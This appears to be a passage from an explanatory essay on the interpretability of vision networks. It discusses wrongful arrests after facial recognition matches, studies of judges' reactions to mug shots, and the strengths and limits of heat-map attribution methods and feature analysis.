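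The investigator, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had already told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. O'Connell left all of this out of his arrest warrant application. He included the 93% figure and said that the manager had picked Dillon's photograph out of six. She had written that she was completely sure.

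Deputies arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Dillon sued in June 2026. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES and was initially a defendant, told ABC News that results "are never 'matches'" and that only the officers who misused them were liable (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*, 2026).

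An explanation of the match might not have protected Dillon. If the software had shown that the eyes and jaw contributed most to the score, that explanation could have been faithful, since Dillon may really have eyes and a jaw like the suspect's. Software can falsely match lookalikes without malfunctioning, and an accurate account of the resemblance might have made O'Connell even more confident. An explanation could have helped if the score had come from the blur or the shadow, which would be a kind of shortcut, but nobody has established that it did.

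Simpler information would have helped O'Connell more. He could have used the rest of the candidate list, a warning about picture quality and a sentence explaining what 93% means. He could also have checked the footage for a scar. The man had apparently ordered his food in advance, so McDonald's might have had his account and payment details, but the ACLU says police never asked for them.

### Angela Lipps and the second look

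Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, in September 2026. During a police investigation into bank thefts, a search with Clearview AI software, which the neighbouring West Fargo police had licensed, had pointed to Lipps. Officers arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. In her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges that she had never been to North Dakota, that no witness from the banks had identified her and that she didn't look like the woman in the footage. She claims to have lost her home, car and belongings while in jail, and is asking for $10 million.

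She spent six months in jail according to the complaint, but five according to Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026). Five fits better with her arrest on July 14 and release on December 24.

Heck apparently did check the match. According to The Western Journal, a detective looked at Lipps's social media and driver's licence and concluded that she matched the suspect because of her "facial features, body type and hairstyle and color". Anyone can understand this explanation, but it only repeats that she resembles the suspect, which is why the software had picked her. Her bank records cleared her because they placed her in Tennessee at the time. Police could have looked for that kind of evidence before they arrested her, without understanding Clearview's network any better.

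### Alain Osorio and the Magic 8 Ball

A federal judge has ruled only on whether Osorio's lawsuit can continue. At that stage he had to assume that Osorio's account was true. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article for Argentine lawyers, gives the details.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and a camera filmed his face clearly. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still through face matching software. It returned a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer decided that both belonged to the same man, for reasons that don't appear in the record. Osorio and the suspect were both black men with facial hair, but they had different features, haircuts, complexions and head shapes. Kilmer swore that he had found the mug shot with "investigative tools" and that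 it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he had been at work in Nebraska.

On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his central point, that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden what he did, but Meredith answered that some violations are too obvious to need one. Meredith imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then applies for a warrant citing his "investigative tools".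 He wrote that face matching is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it without question is much the same mistake. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he may still get immunity if the evidence turns out differently.

According to Osorio, interpretability would have made no difference here. Anyone who compared the two photographs could have seen that the men looked different, and one call to an employer would have resolved any remaining doubt.

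### What counts as corroboration

Dillon's case is harder than Osorio's because it also had a witness. In a photo line-up, police place the suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent and have chosen because they look like him. If software has picked the suspect out of millions because he looks like the offender, he will probably look more like the offender than any filler does. The witness may therefore choose him because of the same resemblance.

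A witness's pick is much weaker evidence of guilt if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike of the culprit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 5% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the suspect was one of 11 equally likely candidates, the odds rise from 1:10 to 1.6:1, a probability of 62%. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The pick then multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, and the probability of guilt is 14%.

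The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the lookalike from a photo line-up. In one of the 15 cases, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. She sued, but in August 2025 a federal judge dismissed her claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. Kilmer had only the match, while the Detroit officer also had the line-up. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up, which seems right. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone locations, payments or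 number plates, is a much better check.

### What the defence may see

All three plaintiffs went free before trial. If prosecutors continue with a case, the defendant has to challenge the identification in court, so he needs to know how police made it. In a 2015 case from Jacksonville, an analyst sent detectives a photograph of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the software had rated the match as low confidence. The ACLU says the courts didn't give Lynch enough information to challenge the match.

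A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), ruling that the defendant was entitled to details of the facial recognition search that identified him. Police had security footage of a man who had robbed a shop at gunpoint. Analysts in New Jersey found no match, so detectives sent the footage to the New York police, where an analyst chose a still and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photo line-ups. Arteaga asked for the name of the software, its error rates and source code, the original picture and any edits, the other candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision because Arteaga needed this material to test how reliable the identification was.

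Most of the items on Arteaga's list concern the search rather than the inside of the network. He probably couldn't learn from the source code why his template was close to the robber's, because that depends on the numbers the network learned in training. But an expert with access to the software could run other stills from the same footage. If five stills of one man produced five different top candidates, the match would be very weak evidence, and a jury could understand why.

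None of this is possible if the defence doesn't know that police ran a facial recognition search. Criminal Legal News warns that a police report may attribute an identification to "subsequent investigation" and leave out the software. In Cleveland, detectives didn't tell the judge who signed a search warrant that they had used Clearview to identify their murder suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert. They found a gun in his home. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge compared the match to an anonymous tip and excluded the evidence. An appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider because he hadn't properly stated his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law.

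Tolbert's case also shows how an explanation can address the wrong question. The killer's face wasn't visible in the footage of the murder. Police had found a man with a similar build, clothes and walk in a recording from six days later, and they searched for his face instead. Even a complete account of why that face matched Tolbert's photograph couldn't have shown that the man in the second recording was the killer.

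There is a legal argument that explanations matter even when a match is accurate. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that probable cause isn't a matter of statistics, and that police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing so that a judge can examine the inference. An officer who has only a score from a deep vision model can't do that. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) that an alert from a trained drug dog can provide probable cause, even though the dog can't explain it. The court looked at how well the dog had performed in training. A dog sniffs one car at a time, though, while a face search compares the probe image with millions of people, nearly all of whom police have no other reason to suspect.

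### Reading a judge through mug shots

Researchers have also used a deep vision model to study how judges make decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, this should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or that police will arrest him again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether it also depends on his face.

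The study used records and mug shots from 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. Judges had jailed about 23% of the defendants. One model learned to predict the judge's decision from age, gender, current charge and prior record. A CNN learned to predict it from the pixels of the mug shot alone. No person appeared in both the training and test data, so the CNN couldn't do well by recognising someone it had already seen.

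The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the models could predict, depending on the measure. Its share of all the variation is smaller, since much of what judges do is unpredictable. The CNN's AUC was 0.625, where 0.5 would be chance. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest, compared with only 4.8 points between people facing violent and non-violent charges. The paper's introduction attaches the higher rate to the lowest quarter, but this must be a slip, because an AUC well above 0.5 means that judges jailed defendants whose faces scored high more often.

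The network learned to predict what judges do, so its predictions don't show that a face reveals who will commit a crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the face's predictive power to mistakes by the judges. The judges were deciding on detention before trial, so the study isn't evidence about sentencing either.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then tried to find out what the network had picked up. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits from earlier psychology research (dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence) together explained only 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. To look for other features, they used a second network to generate artificial mug shots and altered each one until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as much as possible. This produced pairs of faces that were alike except in whatever affected the prediction. Comparing real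 mug shots of high and low scorers would have been less useful, because any two real faces differ in many ways.

The researchers paid people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, and told them whether they were right. They didn't interpret the pairs themselves because they might have seen whatever they expected to see. At first the participants did only a little better than chance, but their accuracy soon rose to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in their own words, many said that some faces looked well-groomed and others unkempt. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. In a second round, with grooming held constant, participants noticed that some faces were heavier, meaning wider, rounder or puffier.

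Judges released defendants more often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least. Both gaps were larger than the gap between defendants facing violent and non-violent charges. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern.

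Most explanation methods don't get a test this good. People could describe what they learned from the altered pictures, and others could check those descriptions against real photographs. The core findings also broadly held up on 19,009 cases that the researchers hadn't touched until a journal accepted the paper.

The study still doesn't establish that good grooming causes judges to release defendants. Judges hear the police report and statements in court, which the network didn't have, and some of that information might be correlated with an unkempt appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features, grooming and heaviness of the face, weren't simply stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also asked people to play the judge using randomly altered mug shots, and the participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy faces. But the participants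 weren't judges, and their decisions didn't affect real defendants.

### The "criminality" classifier

In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained several classifiers to predict from a man's face whether he was a criminal. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled as criminals. Their CNN classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly. They concluded that criminals and non-criminals have measurably different faces, and pointed to the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the eyes and an angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

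Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov responded to Wu and Zhang's work in a 2017 essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*. The photographs of criminals came from the police and the others came from the internet, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart. In the examples that Wu and Zhang printed, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling faintly, while the criminals did neither. A smile also changes the lip and the angle of the mouth. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the clothes, but any smiles would still be visible in the cropped photographs.

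Even if the photographs were perfectly matched, the label "criminal" would still be a problem, because it records what police and courts decided about a man whose face they could see. If judges react to faces in the way that Ludwig and Mullainathan found, a network could learn from such labels which faces officials respond to badly, and its owner could mistake this for a sign of crime. The main difference between the two studies is that Ludwig and Mullainathan treat the decision as a human act that may be wrong, while the other study treats it as the truth about the defendant.

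Base rates would also make such a classifier useless in practice. If it were right about 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else, and 1% of people were criminals, then among 10,000 people it would flag 90 of the 100 criminals and 990 of the 9,900 others. About 92% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

### Are judges held to a lower standard?

If judges respond to grooming without knowing it, there may be no reason to demand more transparency from a machine. John Zerilli and colleagues raised this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). Like Lipton, they argue that human decisions are opaque too, since psychologists have found that people's accounts of why they did something are often wrong. Courts nevertheless accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues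 think that algorithms should meet the same standard by giving the sort of practical reasons that people give each other, and that a full account of a network's inner workings is too much to ask.

The mug-shot study supports the premise. A judge who writes "flight risk" may sincerely believe it and still have reacted to an unshaven face.

One reply is that stated reasons are useful even if they don't fully account for the causes of a decision. A judge who gives a reason is committed to it. A lawyer can show that the reason is false or that the law doesn't allow it, and an appeals court can overturn the decision on that ground, as Loomis tried to get a court to do. A similarity score comes with no such reason to challenge. In a 2022 paper defending a double standard for humans and algorithms, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh add that everyday reasons may not be enough for algorithms. People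 can understand each other in terms of beliefs and goals, but those terms may not capture how a network works, in which case someone has to examine how it was built.

A flawed algorithm can also affect more people than a judge with an odd prejudice, who affects only the defendants in one courtroom. At least 196 law enforcement agencies had access to FACES in 2022, so if its algorithm confuses the members of some group, those people are at risk whenever any of these agencies runs a search.

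A network is also much easier to examine than a judge. An engineer can test it on 10,000 versions of a face overnight, and its output won't be affected by fatigue, memory of earlier versions or a wish to look fair. Nobody can test a judge this way, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had to build a model of judges first. A stricter standard for machines is therefore partly justified because they can meet it easily.

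The objection is strongest against a policy that bans a machine for being opaque and then leaves the decision to people whom no one examines. People were also opaque in the wrongful arrests. NIST can measure how often an algorithm confuses two faces, but we still don't know why Kilmer decided that a stranger's Facebook profile belonged to Osorio.

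## Heat maps that show where a network looked

An engineer can run a network again on the same picture and calculate how much each part of the picture affected the result. This usually produces an **attribution map**, a heat map that scores each region of an image by its influence on the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to find the source tag on the horse pictures. A network processes every pixel, so the maps don't literally show where it looked, though people often describe them that way. The methods for making maps also measure influence in different ways.

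### Three ways to make a map

The simplest heat map, called a gradient map, shows the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. Training by gradient descent uses the same calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each learned number. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise the "pedestrian" score by 0.03, the slope is 3 and the map has a bright spot there. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the pixels. Gradient maps often look grainy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

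A slope describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a cause. Suppose the score is the sum of two pixel values but can't exceed 1, and both pixels are at 1. Darkening either one slightly changes nothing, so both slopes are 0, although the score would drop to 0 if both pixels were black. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging each pixel's slope along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplying that average by the change in the pixel. In this example the slopes are 1 until both pixels reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the score of 1.

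LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested on their husky and wolf classifier, works without access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy. Then it fits a linear model that gives each patch one weight. Suppose the "cyclist" score is 0.9 for a picture with a wheel and a helmet, 0.85 without the helmet, 0.2 without the wheel and 0.15 without either. The wheel gets a weight of 0.7 and the helmet 0.05, and these weights reproduce all four scores. But if the network gives 0.9 to the full picture and 0.1 to each of the others, a plain linear fit gives each part a weight of 0.4. It then predicts 0.3 for the wheel alone instead of 0.1, and the map doesn't show that the score is high only when both parts are visible.

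Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of a CNN. Units there tend to respond to parts of objects, but still have a position in the image. Each filter in the layer produces a feature map, A_k. Grad-CAM calculates the slope of the class score y with respect to every cell of that map and averages the slopes over its Z cells to get a weight:

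α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k).

Suppose the class is "pedestrian" and there are two feature maps with four cells each. The first, [[1, 0], [0, 0]], responds to something in the top left corner, perhaps a head. The second, [[0, 0], [0, 2]], responds to something in the bottom right corner, perhaps a wheel. If the slopes in the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its weight is 0.5. The second map has a weight of −0.25, because a stronger response to the wheel lowers the "pedestrian" score. The weighted sum is [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]], and the heat map is

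[[0.5, 0], [0, 0]].

The wheel counted against "pedestrian" in the weighted sum as strongly as the head counted for it, but the heat map doesn't show the wheel. A picture with no wheel would give the same map. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other objects, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the slopes. Here it gives [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], which shows the wheel but not the head. An investigator who wants to know why a network failed to report a pedestrian would need this second map at least as much as the first.

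### What a location leaves out

A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected there or why that affected the output. A bright patch over a pedestrian's head could mean that the network responded to the face, a helmet or the dark wall behind.

Selvaraju and colleagues had to fill this gap when they trained a CNN to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search but got only 82% right in a later test. The heat maps covered faces and hair, which was a useful lead, but the researchers needed the pattern of errors to interpret it. Judging by the maps alone, the network could have been using surgical caps. But it was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which suggested that it relied on gender. In the search results,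 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and the network became more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers count as robustness, although the network had given both animals a probability of practically zero. A map that fits neatly over a pedestrian therefore doesn't show that the network would report one.

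### Maps that survive random weights

Replacing a trained network's learned numbers with random ones makes its outputs worthless, so an explanation of those outputs should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising one layer after another, starting at the output end, and comparing each new map with the original. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together to get finer detail.

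In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could only have memorised these labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The Guided Backprop map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit. Maps from this method looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

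In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. The sign of each pixel's score shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class, but these signs lost any relation to the originals almost at once. Someone who views such a map without the signs sees a bird and cannot tell that the network is broken.

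Guided Backprop builds on the method that Zeiler and Fergus used to redesign AlexNet. A theoretical analysis that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that both methods partly reconstruct the input picture. The redesigned network did have a lower error rate, but the sharpness of the pictures the method produced is weak evidence of what the network's filters had learned.

Other researchers have since qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single bird in the middle, even a poor map is likely to highlight it. The study therefore used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, both Guided Backprop and plain gradients passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the original test as a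 minimum that even the most naive method should meet. Newer designs can meet it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a vision transformer built for patch-level explanations changed greatly when its weights were randomised.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A map can depend on the network and still fail to reveal a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to see whether maps would expose them. In one experiment, a network sorted hand X-rays by bone age, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the youngest group. In others they used stripes or a blurred background, and they repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

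They first checked that the networks used the shortcut. A network counted as faulty if adding the tag to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the tagged class. A normal network had to assign fewer than 10% of them to that class. They then made maps for tagged images and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

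| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag both for the faulty networks and for networks that ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient map of the normal network came closer to marking only the tag than the map of the faulty one did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a network that had nothing wrong with it.

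She would also need a tagged image, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The methods gave no reliable warning on untagged images, and they did poorly with the blurred background even when it was present. Similarly, Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the blue padding when they inspected heat maps by hand.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. Warning people about possible shortcuts didn't change either figure. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it had received a warning and used a different kind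 of method, one that tests a network for a named concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some of these methods may detect shortcuts that nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, so their results don't establish how well it would do.

### A proof about attribution

Some methods have a limit that refining them can't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, as the two halves did in the example above. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients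 has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The problem appears even in a model with one pixel. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the pixel's actual value is 0.8. Model A scores 0.5 at the baseline, falls to 0.2 when the pixel is at 0.6, and then rises steadily, passing 0.5 at 0.8. Model B scores 0.5 for every pixel value. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both. A user therefore can't use the attribution to tell the models apart, even though brightening the pixel from 0.8 to 0.9 raises model A's score by 0.15 and leaves model B's unchanged.

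The theorem extends this to many features and to any rule for reading the attributions. Suppose a user wants to detect some behaviour near a particular image, such as a score that rises when a pixel gets brighter. Sensitivity is her chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is her chance of correctly rejecting it in a model that doesn't. For the worst case among a rich enough class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks,

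specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it gives 0.5 for each.

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers all networks in the class, but individual maps can still be right, and training might rarely produce the networks for which they fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten CNNs on each of three standard small-image datasets and used the maps to predict what would happen when they changed single pixels. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, and so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is a hard test because people read heat maps by region, but the results still count against using a small detail's score to predict what would happen if that detail changed.

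*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which appears even in very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features. In the cyclist example, a single score for the wheel and helmet together could convey information that two separate weights can't.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct method, changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one pixel can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the pixel. By their formula, n runs with random changes detect the effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five runs. For ten pixels that may interact, the engineer needs about 20,000 runs to get above 90%. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so the engineer needs some idea of what to change.

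### What people make of the maps

Even a faithful map helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people Guided Grad-CAM maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and asked which seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the more accurate network scored an average of 1.27. But both networks had classified all the images correctly, so the study couldn't show whether maps help people notice mistakes.

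*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM. Some participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Others saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures summarize results across the study, not for Grad-CAM alone.

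The researchers hid the names of the classes, because people might otherwise have answered from their own knowledge. That isolates the effect of the explanation, but an engineer normally knows that the network predicted "cyclist", which might help her spot an implausible map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, though its main concern is with methods that compare an image to stored examples. That criticism applies less to the four-choice result, since each answer was either right or wrong.

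Like the first group, a juror or crash investigator would probably see one decision and one plausible map. Another user study, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Checking attention against the steering

Some driving networks produce a heat map as part of their computation. In the network that Kim and Canny trained to steer, an attention layer gives each region of the camera image a weight that determines how much it contributes to the later layers' input. A large weight doesn't guarantee that the region influences the steering, because the later layers may not use what it contributes.

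Kim and Canny therefore added their filter. As *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes it, the program samples points from the attention map, groups them into clusters and outlines each cluster. It then blanks out the outlined region in the camera image and runs the network again, keeping the region on the map if the steering prediction changes. For example, the program would keep a lane line if blanking it out moved the predicted angle from 3 degrees to 1, but remove a billboard if blanking it out left the angle at 3. In tests on three datasets totaling 16 hours of driving, adding attention didn't make the steering worse, and the regions that influenced it included many cues that human drivers use.

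The filter can miss causes that substitute for each other. If the network can steer by either of two lane lines, blanking out one leaves the steering angle unchanged, so testing each line separately could remove both from the map. The network's training data may also not have included blank shapes on the road, so the steering might change because of the shape itself. Filling the area with ordinary road surface would be a fairer test.

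Newer driving papers often question heat maps, sometimes for the wrong reason. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites the randomisation test as a reason to distrust post-hoc maps, including Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM passed the test. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither pictures nor words alone are a complete explanation, and combines heat maps with written reasons. This view fits the doctor and nurse case, where the location was only part of the explanation.

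### A map as a guess to test

The best argument for heat maps is that they help an engineer choose which experiment to try first. The Grad-CAM map for a standard CNN has 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Blanking out each cell in turn takes 196 runs of the network, and blanking out every pair takes another 19,110. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. If the map is bright in one corner, the engineer can start by blanking out the cells there.

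A map used in this way doesn't have to be right every time. Lapuschkin and colleagues altered pictures to check whether the highlighted tag mattered. The same experiment would have revealed a false alarm like those in the table above. Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise checked people's guesses about altered mug shots against real mug shots. Adebayo and colleagues, though critical of the maps, accept that they can help an engineer confirm a visible shortcut she already suspects. She should make the maps from images that contain the shortcut, and for the class it favours.

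This defence doesn't cover faults that no map reveals, such as a dependence on blur or on an object missing from the test images. A carmaker therefore can't treat sensible-looking maps as proof that a network is safe. Houben and colleagues include pixel attribution in their survey of safety methods, but conclude that most methods address only one kind of weakness and that a safety case will usually need several methods. A crash investigator would also need to rerun the network on altered video, and the heat map would only help her decide what to paint over.

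## Reading the features inside a network

A heat map can highlight a car without showing whether the network responded to its wheels, its windows or the road underneath. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out by locating features, which are properties of an image that the network has learned to detect, in the network's units. In a CNN, a unit is usually one filter together with the feature map it produces, and its activation is the strength of its response.

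### A car detector made of windows and wheels

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe what they learned from thousands of hours of studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. One unit in its later middle layers responds to cars. Its connections to earlier units show how: windows excite it at the top of its patch of the image, and wheels excite it at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with invented weights and an extra unit for car bodies:

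car = max(0, windows above − windows below + wheels below − wheels above + 0.5 × body).

If each part of an upright car has an activation of 1, the unit's activation is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the car is lying on its roof, the sum is −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the activation is 0. Anyone who reads these weights can predict, without running the network, that the unit will miss an overturned car.

Olah and colleagues call a group of connected features like this a circuit. They argue that claims about circuits are easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Their best evidence concerns curve detectors, simpler units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector's response faded and the next one's grew. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following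 their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a far more demanding test than asking whether an explanation looks plausible. But nobody has explained the role of many small weights in the original detectors.

### Matching units to outlined objects

Few companies could spend thousands of hours on each network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the first step, which is to name the units. They gathered pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then compared these with the labelled regions for every concept. The score is the intersection over union:

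IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region.

If a unit marks 10,000 pixels, cars cover 42,000, and 6,000 pixels are in both regions, the score is 6,000/46,000, or 0.13. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score is above 0.04. An overlap of only 2,100 pixels would give 2,100/49,900, or 0.042, so a unit could qualify as a car detector with 79% of its marked pixels outside any car. The researchers say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare. Still, an engineer shouldn't assume that a unit labeled "car" responds only to cars.

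People also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. In its last convolutional layer, they could agree on a description for 194 of the 256 units, and they accepted the automatic label for 71% of those, or about 138 units (54% of the layer). The same calculation gives only 22% for the first layer, partly because the labelled pictures had few concepts that suited the simple patterns its units detect.

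In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced each unit in that last layer with a random mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts they could find fell by 80%. The mixing loses no information, so with a matching change in the next layer, the network would classify every picture exactly as before. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even though one is much easier to read.

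### Drawing a unit's favourite picture

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and doesn't need labelled pictures. The computer calculates how each pixel affects a unit's activation, then changes the pixels step by step to raise it. For the car detector, the result might be a jumble of windows above wheels. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced a unit's responses to existing photographs.

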